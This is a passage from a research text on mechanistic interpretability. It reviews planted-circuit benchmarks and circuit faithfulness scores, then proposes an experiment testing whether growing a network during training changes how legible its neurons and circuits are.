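For language-model methods, the closest thing to a known answer is a transformer in which researchers have implanted a circuit. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 of these transformers. Most of the circuits come from Tracr, a tool that converts short programs into transformer weights. Tracr's transformers are unrealistic, with mostly zero weights and no superposition, so Gupta and colleagues trained new ones to carry out the same programs.

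Suppose a program counts the brackets in a text and then checks whether the count is even. Replacing a count of 3 with a count of 4 from another text changes the program's answer. Training rewards the transformer for changing its answer in the same way when the matching component's activity is replaced with its activity on the other text. Training also penalizes any change in the answer when the same swap is made in a component outside the planted circuit. Without this penalty, a transformer could get every answer right while computing the answers partly outside the circuit.

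These transformers can't test growth order directly, because training forces each step of the program into an assigned component. The components are whole attention heads and layers, not neurons. Each model also performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

They could still be useful for checking the measurements. A researcher could widen one of these models by copying neurons without changing its function. Since the planted circuit would not change, any change in a neuron-level circuit score would come from the measure. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components in 84 such circuits, which could serve as an answer key for testing judges.

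In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual faithfulness score correctly ranks pairs of equally large circuits by how well they reproduce the model's answers on new inputs. On the ten planted-circuit tasks they tested, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 0.7–16.3% of pairs when the removed parts were given values from other inputs. When the removed parts were set to zero, the error rate reached 70% on two tasks. An experiment on growth should therefore give removed parts values from other inputs and check the chosen circuits on new examples.

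### A matched comparison of activation functions

An informal online experiment shows how to match networks on an algorithmic task, and how hard it is to decide what counts as clean. It compared ReLU networks with two kinds that multiply weighted sums together, bilinear and SwiGLU. All had the same embedding size, number of hidden units and optimizer, and all exceeded 99% accuracy on addition with 97 numbers. The bilinear network's output pattern used almost all frequencies about equally, as the mathematical ideal does. The ReLU network's pattern concentrated on five to seven frequencies, and the experimenter judged it messier.

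Nanda and colleagues, however, explained in detail a network that uses only a handful of frequencies. A very readable network can therefore score low on a measure that rewards similarity to the full mathematical operation. The patterns for the ReLU and SwiGLU networks also came from their outputs, so they don't show how the computation is divided among individual neurons. The experimenter acknowledges that the tasks are artificial, the networks have only one layer and the main results use one seed. A study of growth could copy the matching but should measure the neurons directly and define legibility before looking at the results.

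### A proposed experiment

The design below is a proposal that a small group could carry out. It uses two tasks:

- **Modular addition with 59 numbers.** The network has a trainable embedding of 128 values per number and one hidden layer that ends with 128 ReLU neurons. It trains on 75% of the 3,481 pairs.
- **A Boolean formula with eight clauses.** This is Kong and colleagues' task of detecting whether any group of four inputs is fully on, with eight groups. The hidden layer ends with 16 ReLU neurons.

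Many sets of frequencies can solve the first task, so the order of growth could affect which set a network learns. The second task has one correct grouping of inputs, so mistakes are easy to recognise. Kong and colleagues' eight-neuron networks were already crowded, so the experiment can also test whether growth relieves or preserves crowding.

Grown networks start with half their final neurons and double once. All runs use AdamW, the optimizer that Nanda and colleagues used, with the same weight decay.

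| Run | What happens |
|---|---|
| Noisy copies | A quarter of the way through training, every neuron gains a copy, with equal and opposite noise on the pair |
| Fresh neurons | At the same point, new neurons arrive in random order with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights |
| Fresh neurons, old ones frozen | The same, but the old neurons' incoming weights stop changing |
| Fresh neurons, different order | The same set of neurons, but the most specialized ones come first |
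| Fresh neurons, late | The new neurons arrive three quarters of the way through |
| Fixed-size | All neurons are present from the first step |
| Fixed-size, small start | The same, with much smaller starting weights |
| Fixed-size, same resets | Half the neurons have their optimizer memory cleared when the others would have grown |

The first three runs use the growth methods. They don't include the gradient-based method of Evci and colleagues because the Boolean task has only one output, which would limit that method to adding one distinct neuron at a time.

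The frozen run also tests the measures. Old neurons that were crowded when they froze must still be crowded at the end, so a measure that doesn't detect the crowding isn't sensitive enough.

For the run with a different order, researchers draw every neuron's starting incoming weights in advance and rank the neurons by how specialized those weights are. Swapping two random halves wouldn't change the average result, because either half is equally likely to come first.

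Researchers should run a pilot to check that the half-size networks can learn both tasks and that, on modular addition, one growth time comes before the network generalizes and the other after. They should also extend some of the runs with late growth until the new neurons have trained for as long as those added early.

The three measures are:

1. **Polysemanticity.** For each neuron, let sₖ be the strength of its incoming weights at frequency k, or from group k in the Boolean task. Its specialization is Σₖ sₖ⁴ / (Σₖ sₖ²)², the score that He and colleagues use for frequencies. A neuron with a single frequency scores 1, and one with strengths 3 and 1 scores 82/100 = 0.82. The network's score is the average over neurons, weighted by the size of their outgoing weights so that idle neurons count for little.
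2. **Modularity.** Assign each neuron to its strongest frequency or group, then remove each set of neurons in turn. The score is the share of the damage that affects the set's own frequency or clause. If removing one clause's neurons causes 90 errors and 81 involve that clause, the score is 0.9.
3. **Circuit clarity.** Find the smallest number of neurons that keeps the loss below a fixed level, for the whole addition task or for one clause. Give removed neurons values from other inputs, and test the circuit on new examples. Merge near-identical neurons first, and report the unmerged result as well.

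Researchers should also report the participation ratio, the number of frequencies, distance irrelevance and the scores of untrained networks. These would help explain a difference but wouldn't count as extra chances to find one.

Comparing three growth methods with the fixed-size network on three measures and two tasks gives 18 tests. With the Holm correction, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the strictest threshold takes about 118 seeds per run type, so 120 is sensible. Training each type for three lengths would also allow comparisons at equal loss and at equal compute. Eight run types, two tasks, 120 seeds and three training lengths make 5,760 runs. At two minutes each, they would take eight days on one machine. Starting with only the fresh-neuron and ordinary fixed-size runs would take two days.

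| Possible result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Grown networks differ from every fixed-size control at equal loss | Growth itself probably affects legibility on these tasks. The next step would be a pruned control and a larger task. |
| Grown networks match the fixed-size run with the same resets, and both differ from the ordinary one | The resets cause the difference, so adding neurons during training isn't necessary. |
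| Grown networks match the fixed-size run with a small start, and both differ from the ordinary one | Growth has much the same effect as small starting weights, as saddle-to-saddle theory suggests it might. |
| Only noisy copies differ | Inherited weights matter more than growth order. A fixed-size network that starts with duplicate neurons could confirm this. |
| A different order or a later growth step changes the result | The sequence or timing matters, so a finding about one schedule doesn't apply to growth in general. |
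| The difference disappears at equal loss | The networks differed in how well they had learned the task, and growth has no separate effect on legibility. |
| The measures disagree | Growth changes some aspects of legibility but not others. Clearer neurons with larger circuits, for example, could mean that more neurons share each job. |
| No measure differs, and the plausible range stays within half a standard deviation of zero | Growth order has little effect here, provided the measures did detect crowding in the frozen networks. |
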